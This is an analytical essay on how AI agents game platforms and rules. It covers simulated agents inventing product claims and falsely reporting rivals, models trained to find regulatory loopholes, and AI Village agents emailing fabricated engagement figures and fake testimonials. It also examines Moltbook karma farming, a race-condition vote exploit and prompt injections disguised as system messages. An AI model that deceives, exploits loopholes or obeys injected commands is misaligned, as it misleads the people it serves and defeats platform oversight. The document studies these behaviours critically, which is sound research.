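In El and Zou's experiment, the model competes with one alternative message at a time and gets no information about what its competitors are doing. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put 16, 32 or 64 agents on one simulated platform. Each agent had a product to promote and was told to maximise engagement. In each of 15 rounds, every agent published a post, and 64 simulated readers looked through all the posts and either chose one or abstained. An agent's score was the number of readers who chose its post. There were at most 64 votes per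 round, so one agent's gain was usually another's loss. Before posting again, each agent received its own score and a feed of the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts.

The agents also had nine advertising rules adapted from Meta's, including a ban on deceptive claims, and could report any agent that broke them. In the simplest version, any single report removed its target for the rest of the run.

Half the agents were meant to behave badly. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The well-behaved agents in these runs had equivalent training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents had no special training and were only prompted to win at all costs and ignore ethics. Two harsher versions of the prompt hinted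 at or explicitly suggested using the reporting system against rivals.

The agents trained on bad advice and code broke the advertising rules substantially more often than their counterparts, by inventing product claims and faking endorsements. They also discovered that they could get rid of a competitor by reporting it. One said it would report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition", though nobody had trained or told it to do that.

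For agents that were prompted but not specially trained, the amount of false reporting depended on the prompt's wording. Agents told simply to win at all costs filed only modestly more false reports than well-behaved agents. When the prompt hinted at removing rivals, they filed nearly as many as the specially trained agents. In the terms used earlier, false reporting under the hinted and explicit prompts is instructed abuse, while the specially trained agents found the tactic unprompted.

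The well-behaved agents competed for the same votes and saw the same feed as the others, but they rarely filed false reports and broke fewer rules. Prompting agents to compete for an audience was evidently not enough to produce the others' level of misconduct within 15 rounds. However, the well-behaved agents were trained on good examples, which may have made them better behaved than an ordinary model, so this result doesn't establish how an off-the-shelf agent would act.

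More crowding didn't raise the rate of false reports, which stayed about the same whether there were 16 agents or 64, and whether the feed showed 4 posts or 16. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reporting may benefit agents at any level of competition, or that current models aren't sophisticated enough to adjust to the competition.

The clearest change over the rounds was in which agents remained. When the specially trained bad agents took part, honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Ye and Steinhardt tracked these removals round by round, but they measured rule-breaking only by whether an agent ever broke a rule, so their results can't show whether posts became more deceptive as agents saw which posts won.

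### Which kinds of enforcement worked

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four less naive systems. *Checked* has a small language model examine the target's recent posts before removing it. *Backfire* does the same but removes the reporter if the check finds nothing wrong. The other two, *RepVote* and *EscRepVote*, give each reporter a reputation.

In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has the reputation

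(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

which starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for its target. The platform checks the target once that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to back it up.

Agents can file false reports and still keep a good reputation by mixing in true ones. An agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false and still finish with a score of 2/3. EscRepVote therefore counts each false report more heavily than the last, with the first counting as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on. Under this rule, the same agent can file at most nine false reports out of 300 without falling below 2/3.

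The next table shows how well each system distinguished rule-breaking agents from innocent ones on the simulated social platform. Removing agents at random would score 1. A system that always removed twice as large a share of the rule-breakers as of the innocent agents would score 2.

| System | Trained on bad advice and code | Prompted to win | Prompted with a hint | Prompted explicitly to abuse reports |
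|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 1.34 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 3.26 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.94 |

When the prompt told bad agents to abuse the reporting system, removing every reported agent worked worse than removing agents at random. Backfire worked best there because the abusers kept filing false reports and getting themselves removed. It did badly against agents that were only trying to win, since it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. EscRepVote performed close to the best system except under explicit abuse, where it also needed 71% more checking than Checked. It never removes agents for false reporting, so it can remove a false reporter only after someone else reports that agent for breaking an advertising rule.

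All these scores measure which agents were removed, not whether the remaining agents wrote more honest posts, and a violation that nobody reported went unpunished. The simulation also didn't let a removed agent return under another name, which is an obvious way to evade removal. If it could return, it would start with a reputation of 2/3, enough for its first report to trigger a check, and EscRepVote's escalating penalty would start over.

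### Finding gaps in written rules

Ye and Steinhardt's agents broke the rules or abused how the rules were enforced. An agent can also follow a rule literally while defeating its purpose. Liu and colleagues, whose simulated regulations appeared in the comparison of search methods, studied this across 72 rule systems, including 20 that moved invented rules into fictional worlds.

The model being trained reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. A separate model translates the plan into specific actions, works out their consequences and returns a score. A plan that uses a loophole already on the banned list gets no reward. Other plans get a reward based on their rank in the batch, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training then makes the better plans more likely, and every successful exploit is added to the banned list before the next round.

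On the real regulations, 90.85% of the trained model's strategies matched a loophole that an institution later closed. Four other open models, trained the same way, found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, somewhat fewer than the first model. As the earlier comparison showed, a model can find many of these loopholes without this training.

In the airline example, the rules rewarded a traveller for arriving cheaply and let the airline confiscate air miles from travellers who broke its ticket conditions. The trained model recommended booking a flight to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, which can cost less than a direct ticket. It also recommended carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final destination, and not linking a frequent flyer account to such bookings, because the airline might notice the pattern. One plan touched on nine of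 the ten restrictions in the historical record.

Several of these findings bear on platform rules, which also set thresholds and exceptions in writing:

- **Larger penalties mostly caused delay.** Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by as much as 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still recovered most of the historical ones.
- **Narrow bans left the exploit intact.** In five environments, they continued training for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many later plans used the same underlying trick in wording that satisfied the latest ban. A forum that bans identical comments could expect paraphrased ones for the same reason.
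- **Refusals depended on how the request sounded.** Models often declined when someone asked directly for loopholes. They almost never declined when the task was to get a good score, even though the resulting plans exploited the same kinds of gap.
- **Asking the model to check itself caught a minority.** It recognised only 37% of its own discoveries as exploitative.

The simulation differs from real platforms in ways that limit the comparison. The model could see all the rules and scoring criteria, whereas many services keep part of their ranking formula private. It also wrote plans without having to carry them out, so a plan could score well even if a real account would have struggled to execute it. However, the simulation closed each successful loophole before the next round of training, which is faster than most moderators respond.

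### Agents with real accounts

AI Village is a long-running project in which agents built on leading commercial models each have a computer and internet access, and share a group chat. The organisers give the agents a goal in plain language, without training them on it. The project shows what agents can do on real services with only a prompt, though it isn't a controlled experiment.

The agents' goals included creating a popular daily puzzle game and reducing global poverty, for which they built a tool that checks eligibility for benefits. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails promoting the two products to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements, including made-up engagement numbers and testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. One charity politely rejected the benefits tool, but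 over dozens of emails the agents came to describe this as an endorsement and then claimed a worldwide rollout. They had also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

Tekofsky found no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie. One agent noted only that it needed "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" before it produced the engagement numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same goals, sent seven emails, all truthful. The other models sent so few messages that these results are weak evidence about which models are more honest. The results do show that a model can fabricate popularity without anyone training it on an audience's reactions or asking it to deceive.

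A contest in February 2026, in which agents were asked to report news before major outlets did, produced far more output. According to AI Digest's *Compete to report on breaking news before it breaks*, some agents sent Substack subscribers hundreds of separate emails on the first day. An organiser then told them to post at most once an hour or to use GitHub Pages, a free website host, instead. Two days later, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 found that it could download old documents from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, with no apparent limit. By the end of the following day, it had counted 837,453 "stories".

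Publishing that many posts at one an hour would take about 95 years. The limit protected subscribers' inboxes, but it didn't stop the agents from adding to their totals elsewhere. The organisers had not asked for a high total. On the last day, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that its hundreds of stories were all the same credit card advertisement.

On that last day, an organiser asked each agent to submit its five best stories, to be judged on how hard they were to find and how widely they later spread. Under these criteria, having a huge archive helped very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it wasn't sure its choices counted as breaking news, while Claude Opus 4.5 had an early report of a delay to NASA's Artemis II Moon mission, which several large outlets later covered. The criteria came too late to show whether agents would have worked differently under them from the start. A language model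 wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes, so the exact totals may be wrong.

The same caution applies to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), although that page also reproduces the organiser's original instructions. The organiser asked for quality instead of quantity, and for between one and ten videos per channel. Several agents published ten on the first day, and one announced that it had achieved the "maximum goal". They had treated the only number range in the message as a target, despite the plain request for quality.

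The next day, the organiser told them that this was the opposite of what she wanted and capped uploads at one a day. Some agents responded by reviewing one another's drafts in detail, and one admitted that it had put the number of uploads ahead of quality. But according to the same account, another agent joined a day later and published ten videos in two days, and a third reached about forty by the end of the week. The cap seems to have been an instruction in a chat room that nothing on YouTube enforced.

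## Moltbook: karma and account numbers without limits

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with hardly any of the limits that slow agents down on other services. It works much like Reddit, with topic communities, comments, votes and karma, but its members are meant to be agents, while humans watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI did the programming and that he hadn't written "a single line of code" for the site. Within days Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, and a few accounts had far higher karma scores and comment totals than the rest.

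### Joining and checking in

An agent joined Moltbook by sending one request to its API, without logging in. A human was then supposed to vouch for it, although *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. Nothing in this process verified that the new member was an agent, so a person with a few lines of code could post under an agent's name.

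After joining, an OpenClaw agent fetched Moltbook's checklist on a timer, and Moltbook encouraged it in the accompanying text to "be the friend who shows up". Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the checklist and found that Moltbook shortened the interval from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Li's assumption of four hours is therefore right for dates before the change.

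### The 1.5 million agents

In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding a key to the site's database in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Moltbook had set no access rules, so anyone with the key could read everything. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents.

Moltbook had no rate limit on registration either. In Nolan (2026), *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Wiz's Gal Nagli says he could register a million agents in minutes when he tested the platform. A single script could have created most of the agents in the headline figure, so the average of 88 per owner is a poor guide to what a typical owner did.

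Far fewer agents posted on Moltbook than registered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covers 61 days of activity and counts 172,737 agents that had posted, 29% of them exactly once. By then Moltbook's homepage had shown more than 2.8 million registered agents, so about 6% had ever posted. Accounts were so easy to register that the total gave observers almost no information about how many agents were taking part.

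### Where the karma was

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days, along with about 108,000 agent profiles. The median agent had 1 karma and the average was 29. The paper reports the Gini coefficient for karma as 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in another. Both values indicate extreme inequality, on a scale from 0, where every account has the same amount, to 1, where one account has everything. The top account had about 235,000 karma and had written four posts. The top five accounts had a total of 551,000, roughly a sixth of all the karma in the sample, and averaged ten posts each.

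More active agents didn't have noticeably more karma. The correlation between karma and an agent's total number of actions was 0.050, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts didn't earn their karma by taking part. Their figures support this for the top account. No post in their data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so if each upvote is worth about one point, the account's four posts could have earned at most about 31,000. Its other 200,000 points must have come from comments, which agents hardly ever upvoted, from posts or votes that Moltbook later removed, or from somebody altering the number.

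The exposed key also let anyone write to the database until Moltbook fixed the flaw on 1 February. Wiz proved this by editing a live post, and it warns that votes and karma from the exposure period may not be genuine. One record it found was for an agent called KingMolt, which had 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and interprets it as a sign that agents trust accounts with a good record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001. The results may differ mainly because the samples included different accounts, since a handful of accounts like KingMolt, with enormous karma and few followers, can bring the correlation close to zero. Among ordinary accounts, karma was still associated with attention. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that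 the author's karma was the best single predictor of whether a post got a response, though this could just as easily reflect better placement in the feed as trust.

### Why votes carried so little information

On Reddit, votes help readers because many people vote and some votes are negative. On Moltbook, 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts (19,340, against nearly 3.2 million upvotes), compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total. With so few downvotes, a bad post usually had the same score as one nobody had read.

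Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this to the checklist. Agents commented because commenting was on it, but they mostly ignored the advice to upvote good posts, which was in a separate reference file. A post could therefore attract thousands of comments and almost no votes.

The paper also reports that a post's length barely predicted its upvotes (r = 0.063). Length is a crude measure of quality, so I put more weight on how voters treated the worst material.

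The researchers used a classifier to label toxic, manipulative or malicious content. The ten authors who published the most content with these labels received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 196 across all posts and comments, so voters were no harsher on them than on anyone else.

Anyone who wanted karma also had quicker ways to get it than writing well. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a post in which an agent called CircuitDreamer explained a flaw in the voting system, a *race condition*. If one account sends many votes at the same instant, each can pass the check for an earlier vote before the site records any of them. The post included working code that sent 50 votes at once.

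In Zhang and colleagues' data from the first nine days, the four highest-scoring posts had between 586,000 and 731,000 points. The data contain only 27,269 agents, so upvotes from all of them would account for less than 4% of the top post's score. Somebody presumably used the voting flaw, the open database or a huge number of idle accounts, but the public data can't show which. Zerhoudi and colleagues' later collection has no scores close to these, so Moltbook probably corrected or removed them.

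The four posts also distort one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform rewards manipulation because posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored six times as high as normal posts. The four posts supply more than half of the attack posts' combined score, and without them most of the difference could disappear.

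Writing many comments earned little karma by comparison. The average comment received 0.13 upvotes, so an account that wrote 40,000 comments could expect about 5,000 karma. This resembles the heavy-tailed case in the selection model, where one rare trick is worth more than any amount of ordinary activity.

### The comment farm

Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%) in data running to 5 February. Nearly all the comments with a usable timestamp came on 5 February, when Moltbook's written rules already limited each account to 100 comments a day.

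Li concluded that one person ran all four accounts with a script. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. All four almost always commented on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and did so about 12 minutes after publication on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

The short gaps are weaker evidence of a single owner than Li suggests, because separate programs watching the same feed for new posts would also comment close together. The sudden burst on the same day is harder to explain that way. Three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' list, which Li doesn't mention, came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, and all three were about agents awakening or becoming autonomous. Together, this evidence makes a single operator likely. The activity was probably scripted farming, although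 a language model may have written some of the text.

The 32% figure covers only the comments Li collected. Ayan counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, more than ten times Li's total for the whole period. The four accounts' known comments from that day make up less than 3% of Ayan's count. Moltbook's interface returned only some of the comments on busy posts, so Li's collection probably missed comments by these accounts as well as by others, and their true share is unknown.

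### Posts that minted tokens

Most of Moltbook's posts were written to claim cryptocurrency tokens, not for anyone to read. They used MBC-20, a scheme introduced by outside developers, which let an agent claim ("mint") tokens by publishing a short line of code-like text with the token's name and the amount, for instance 100 units of CLAW. A separate website scanned these posts and credited the tokens to the agent, and an owner who had linked a digital wallet could then collect them.

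Moltbook didn't pay for posts, but this scheme did. Ayan classified 62.8% of 2.19 million posts as minting or related token operations. On 9 February, the busiest day for posts, the share was 96%. Only 8.2% of these posts received a comment. The minters made Moltbook's post count useless as a measure of conversation, even though they weren't pursuing karma.

Ayan attributes the spread of minting to owners who configured their agents to do it, which would make it instructed farming. But Ayan also says the data can't show whether a particular agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. A simple script could also publish the same line.

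Zhang and colleagues found one minting message posted 2,411 times under 136 names and treat it as a single coordinated operation. The identical wording alone doesn't show this, because everyone who mints the same token in the same amount has to post the same text. Numbered names are better evidence of a common owner, and the researchers found 301 groups of accounts with matching names, one with 141 members. They found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of agents, but the signs included replying to one's own posts, which an agent can do alone.

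### Asking other agents for upvotes

On a forum whose voters are language models, someone farming karma can try to get votes by writing instructions into a post. *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), documents two campaigns on 31 January by accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman. One had 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them published within one minute. The other had 1,884 posts that looked like friendly greetings but contained text imitating hidden system messages, with fake commands to upvote and follow. This is a *prompt injection*, text designed to make a model treat it as an order.

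10a Labs judged from the bursts of posts that a program was posting directly through Moltbook's interface. Because the two accounts shared wording and timing, it also judged that one operator probably controlled both. An agent that wakes every four hours could not have produced 4,999 posts in a minute, so this was scripted farming aimed at agents.

It is unclear how many agents obeyed, as 10a Labs didn't measure this. Zhang and colleagues classified the replies to attack posts of all kinds and found that 4.9% went along with the request, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 17.0% discussed it as a philosophical question. Replies don't reliably show whether an agent obeyed, because it can upvote without replying, or agree in a reply and do nothing.

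### How much of the activity was human

The large distortions for which researchers have found a likely cause all trace back to people. One person could create a million accounts, single operators probably ran the comment farm and the upvote campaigns, and owners had money to gain from minting. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and infer that people were running most agents interactively. But an agent would follow the same pattern if it ran on a laptop that its owner closed at night. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a separate study of OpenClaw agents, offers more direct evidence of human involvement. Most of the apparently autonomous actions in that study still involved a person, who might restart a failed job or tell the agent to check its email, and the agents rarely took the initiative without explicit instructions.

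Li goes further and argues that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion. Li traced six such themes to the accounts that first posted about them, and none of those accounts posted with the regular timing of an autonomous agent. But only 15.3% of classified accounts did, so six accounts picked at random would have a 37% chance of including none with that timing.

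A more basic problem is that shutdowns and schedule changes can raise an account's timing score without any human influence. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours at the start of February, and Li calculated each score from all of an account's posts. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with 30 such gaps and one of 44 hours, would score about 1.3, which would put it in the human-influenced group. The switch from four hours to 30 minutes has a similar effect. Eight days on the old schedule followed by six on the new one would give a score of about 1.2, even with no shutdown. Li's estimate of the human-influenced share rose from 36.8% to 54.8% when the study period, which originally ended on 5 February, was extended to fourteen days. Li attributes the rise to the longer period and a change of method, but the new schedule may have contributed.

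Li's main check on the method was that accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart. This check is partly circular, because any account that posted both before and after the shutdown necessarily had a long gap in its record, which makes its timing more irregular. In the first version of the paper, accounts with irregular timing also posted more promotional content and were more often linked to throwaway X accounts. Neither association held in the extended version.

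The content and timing of the comments suggest that some of the activity wasn't human. Ayan used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to compare comments with the posts they answered. Real pairs had an average similarity of 0.182, against 0.117 for random pairs. The difference is modest but far too consistent to be chance, and a script that pastes the same comment everywhere wouldn't produce it. A comment can be on topic without supporting or disputing the post, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of pairs. They also report a median wait of 55 seconds for a first comment, which is very quick for a person but easy for a program that reads the post and calls a model.

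*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) uses timestamps accurate to less than a second to identify three early agents whose activity had machine signatures that rule out the possibility that a human was operating them. Three agents are too few to estimate how common autonomy was, and their owners may have chosen their subjects and personalities in advance. Irregular timing doesn't rule out a machine. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of the study had irregular timing, yet many acted at intervals of less than a minute, and one had a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

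10a Labs uses the term "delegated agency" for this middle ground, in which a person writes the configuration and the agent then reads, replies and posts without approval for each step. The term fits ordinary commenting on Moltbook better than either extreme. Many agents probably commented because Moltbook's checklist called for it, but chose for themselves what to write.

None of this shows that an agent started farming karma unprompted. Agents did write about karma, which was the second-largest subject among the heavily commented posts that 10a Labs grouped by topic. One post in Ayan's data complained that agents were writing "high-frequency, low-value comments to farm Karma". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) quotes the clearest statement of intent, from a profile that described its agent as "speedrunning Moltbook karma", but either the agent or its owner could have written it.

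## Moltbook: what happened when the rules changed

Moltbook began adding restrictions within days of opening. Between 31 January and early March 2026 it introduced a comment limit, caps for new accounts, a ban on promoting cryptocurrency and a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post appeared. It published these rules in files that agents downloaded from its server, and the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, kept many of the versions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used these copies to compare what agents did before and after each change. They concluded that hard constraints work on agents and soft guidance doesn't, but their figures, read alongside other researchers' data, support a weaker conclusion.

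### Six changes in five weeks

Besides the checklist that agents fetched on a timer, Moltbook had a longer reference file that described what an agent could do on the site and gave general advice. Moltbook later added a rules file that set limits on activity.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies dated from 30 January to 5 March: 27 of the reference file, 12 of the checklist and 2 of the rules file. They compared each copy with the one before it and found six changes during the period their data cover. For each change, they compared the seven days before it with the seven days after, except for the last, which has only four days after it because their data end on 9 March.

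| Change | Date (2026) | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | 31 January | None visible |
| Check-in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | 5 February | Median wait for a post's first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| First-day caps of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | 8 February | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 |
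| Ban on crypto promotion in the largest community | 14 February | Crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| Puzzle check before posts appear, plus looser rules on following | 25 February | Posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; the spam rate rose 87%, from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| Redesigned checklist | About 1 March | Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that hard constraints, such as caps, rate limits and content filters, changed agents' behaviour almost at once. They say agents ignored soft guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.

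If they are right, a service could restrain agents with a few simple caps. But none of the six comparisons measured karma, so at best they show whether agents became less active, not whether farming became harder or less rewarding.

The windows also overlap because three of the changes came within ten days. The week after one change includes the beginning of the next, and the week before the first-day caps includes both the faster check-ins and part of Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown.

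### The first-day caps

The 88% fall combines posts and comments, but nearly all of it was in comments. New agents averaged about 29 comments on their first day before the caps and about 0.4 afterwards, while their average number of posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57.

New agents averaged more than three posts each, so some must have exceeded the three-post cap. Moltbook either wasn't enforcing the cap or was enforcing it only partly.

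The fall in comments is too large for the cap to explain easily. Each account that reaches the cap adds 20 comments to the total, so an average of 0.4 means that at most 2% of new agents reached it. If the cap alone caused the fall, at most 2% of new agents must have written almost all the comments before the change, more than 1,400 each on their first day. But Moltbook's rules already limited every account to 100 comments a day. If that limit had been working, capping everyone at 20 would have left an average of at least 5.8.

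So the cap can account for the whole fall only if the older limit had failed and a few accounts were flooding the site. This is plausible, because the comment farm's four accounts posted nearly all of their 131,399 comments on one day of the "before" week. If all four had joined that day, they would have added about five comments to the average for that week's 24,478 new agents. But Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the change as reshaping "the onboarding behavior of every new agent overnight", which is very different from stopping a handful of flooders. Medians would show which happened, but the paper reports only averages.

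Established accounts also commented far less. Daily comments peaked at 2.2 million between 4 and 6 February and fell below 10,000 by 11–12 February. On 11 February, 33,790 agents were active, so they averaged fewer than 0.3 comments each. New agents averaged 0.4, about the same as everyone else. The first-day caps didn't apply to older accounts, so the caps can't explain a collapse across the whole site.

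The mix of new agents probably changed too. Ayan counted 73,750 agents posting for the first time on 9 February, at the peak of the token minting. An account that exists to mint tokens has little reason to comment, and only 3.7% of the agents in Ayan's data published both minting posts and ordinary ones. An influx of minters would lower the average number of comments per new agent even if no individual agent changed its behaviour. It might also explain why the average number of communities new agents posted in on their first day fell from 1.42 to 1.04.

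Ayan's count for that one day is higher than the 68,629 new agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in the week after the caps. Their data evidently missed much of the surge, so some of the before-and-after differences they found may reflect how much of the activity they captured.

Two checks on the existing data would help establish whether Moltbook enforced the caps. If it did, many new accounts should have stopped at exactly 3 posts or 20 comments, and none should have gone further. Activity should also jump once an account is 24 hours old and the caps no longer apply.

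### The comment limit and faster check-ins

The limit of 100 comments a day was as strict on paper as the first-day caps, but it had no visible effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the arrival of so many new agents hid any change in how each one behaved. A simpler explanation is that the limit wasn't enforced. The comment farm's accounts averaged almost 33,000 comments each, though the required 20-second gap between comments allows at most 4,320 a day. Among the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of the study, more than a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. Those actions include posts as well as comments, but so many short gaps would be unlikely if the 20-second rule were working.

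Spam accounts kept flooding posts with comments long afterwards. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed Moltbook's first eight months and found 33,578 flooded posts. These were 0.8% of all posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those stored. Their comment totals often stopped at 505, 1,005, 1,505 or 2,005, which De Marzo and colleagues attribute to rate limits in Moltbook's programming interface. If so, the software enforced limits far looser than the 100 comments a day in the written rules.

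The faster check-ins are harder to interpret. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents responded faster once Moltbook shortened the interval, but the median wait for a first comment rose. That wait is weak evidence of how often a typical agent visits, because the first comment comes from the quickest of thousands of accounts. In early February, more than 15,000 agents were active each day. If each checked the site once every four hours, at random moments, then some agent was checking about once a second.

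The share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, which fits the minting wave better. In Ayan's data, 61.3% of ordinary posts received a comment, compared with 8.2% of minting posts, and the busiest day for minting was in the week after the change.

### The crypto ban

Moltbook's "filter" for cryptocurrency was a sentence in the reference file about m/general, the largest community: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Zerhoudi and colleagues do not report any software that blocked such posts.

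The 83% fall in crypto posts probably overstates compliance, because other posts in the community fell almost as much. Crypto's share of posts there went from 40.5% to 35.7%. Combined with the daily counts, these shares imply that other posts fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. If crypto posts had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167. The sentence could therefore account for around 900 fewer crypto posts a day, out of a total drop of nearly 20,000.

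The week before the ban also included 9 February, when minting peaked, so a steep fall was likely even without the ban. Crypto's share of the community kept shrinking, to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, which might be a delayed effect of the ban. But it rebounded to 53.1% the week after, and Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report that Moltbook had lifted the ban.

It's also unclear who could have obeyed it. A fixed script that publishes minting posts never reads the reference file. An agent might read the file, but if its owner has told it to mint tokens, it has conflicting instructions.

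### The puzzle check

The puzzle is a simple arithmetic word problem disguised with stray symbols. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe how it worked when they ran agents on Moltbook in spring 2026, in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. After an agent submits a post or comment, the site returns the puzzle. The agent has five minutes to remove the symbols, find the two numbers and the operation, and send back the answer to two decimal places. Until it does, the post stays pending, hidden from other users. Ten failures lead to suspension.

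An ordinary CAPTCHA is meant to admit humans and stop programs. This one mainly stops simple scripts, because a language model can solve it easily. 10a Labs notes in *When Agents Talk* that a person can also get past it, by hand or with a model's help. The puzzle slows scripted farming, at least until somebody adds a model to the script, but it doesn't stop an agent whose owner has told it to farm.

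After 25 February, posts rose by 160% and the spam rate by 87%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the check failed to reduce spam. But the same update also relaxed Moltbook's instruction to "be VERY selective" about following other agents, and they suggest that this helped spam to spread. Because the two changes arrived together, their effects can't be separated in the data. The redesigned checklist may also have appeared before the end of the "after" week.

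Around nine-tenths of the increase consisted of posts that hadn't passed the check. Verified posts rose from about 7,300 a day before 25 February to about 8,700 afterwards, while pending posts rose from about 3,500 to about 21,100. The verified share of all posts fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and the pending share rose from 28.7% to 66.8%.

If Moltbook kept those posts out of its feeds, the check was blocking most of the surge. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't give separate spam rates for verified and pending posts, so we can't tell from the overall rate how much spam reached readers. They retrieved the pending posts through Moltbook's public interface, so other programs could presumably read them too. The outside website that credits tokens might therefore count a post that never appears in the feed, in which case a minter would have no reason to solve the puzzle.

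The date is also doubtful. Posts with a verified status existed before 25 February, and 10a Labs says Moltbook introduced its CAPTCHA in early February. Zerhoudi and colleagues may have given the date the CAPTCHA appeared in the reference file rather than the date Moltbook started using it.

An earlier start could help explain why comments collapsed between 5 and 12 February. If the puzzle already applied to comments, as it did by spring, it would have stopped the scripts that were producing them in bulk. An enforced check would then have caused the biggest fall in the data, and the before-and-after comparison would have dated that check two or three weeks too late. This is only a possibility, since 10a Labs gives no exact date and mentions the check only for posting.

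### The redesigned checklist

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced its eight-step checklist with a four-step one. Replying to activity on the agent's own posts became the top priority. Moltbook also told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy" and added an anti-spam line: "Do NOT post just because it's been a while."

Posting then fell by 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to the anti-spam line. They list this among the successes of hard constraints, but the line is advice. An agent could still post just because it had been a while, and no server could have checked its reason.

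The drop in posting after the redesign may also simply be activity settling down after a surge. The "before" figure of 33,868 posts a day comes from the surge that followed the 25 February update, and the 17,616 posts a day after the redesign were still 45% above the level in the week before that surge. The exact date of the redesign is unknown, so Zerhoudi and colleagues split their data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first captured the new version. If agents had been using it since 1 March, several days of the "before" period should be counted as "after".

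The other new steps had little effect. Authors took part in 13.1% of their own discussions before the redesign and 12.7% afterwards, even though replying was now the first priority. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, while the share of comments with one rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that replying may take longer to increase. But an agent that fetches the checklist every half hour would have gone through it about 190 times in four days, so if agents did whatever was in it, some change should have been visible by then.

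### Enforcement or the checklist

Agents might follow a rule because Moltbook's server refuses to do what the rule forbids, whether or not they have read it. They could also follow a rule because it is in the checklist they are working through, even without enforcement. Zerhoudi and colleagues include both explanations in their conclusion, describing the successful rules as hard constraints but also writing that agents carried out what was in the checklist and ignored what was only in a reference document.

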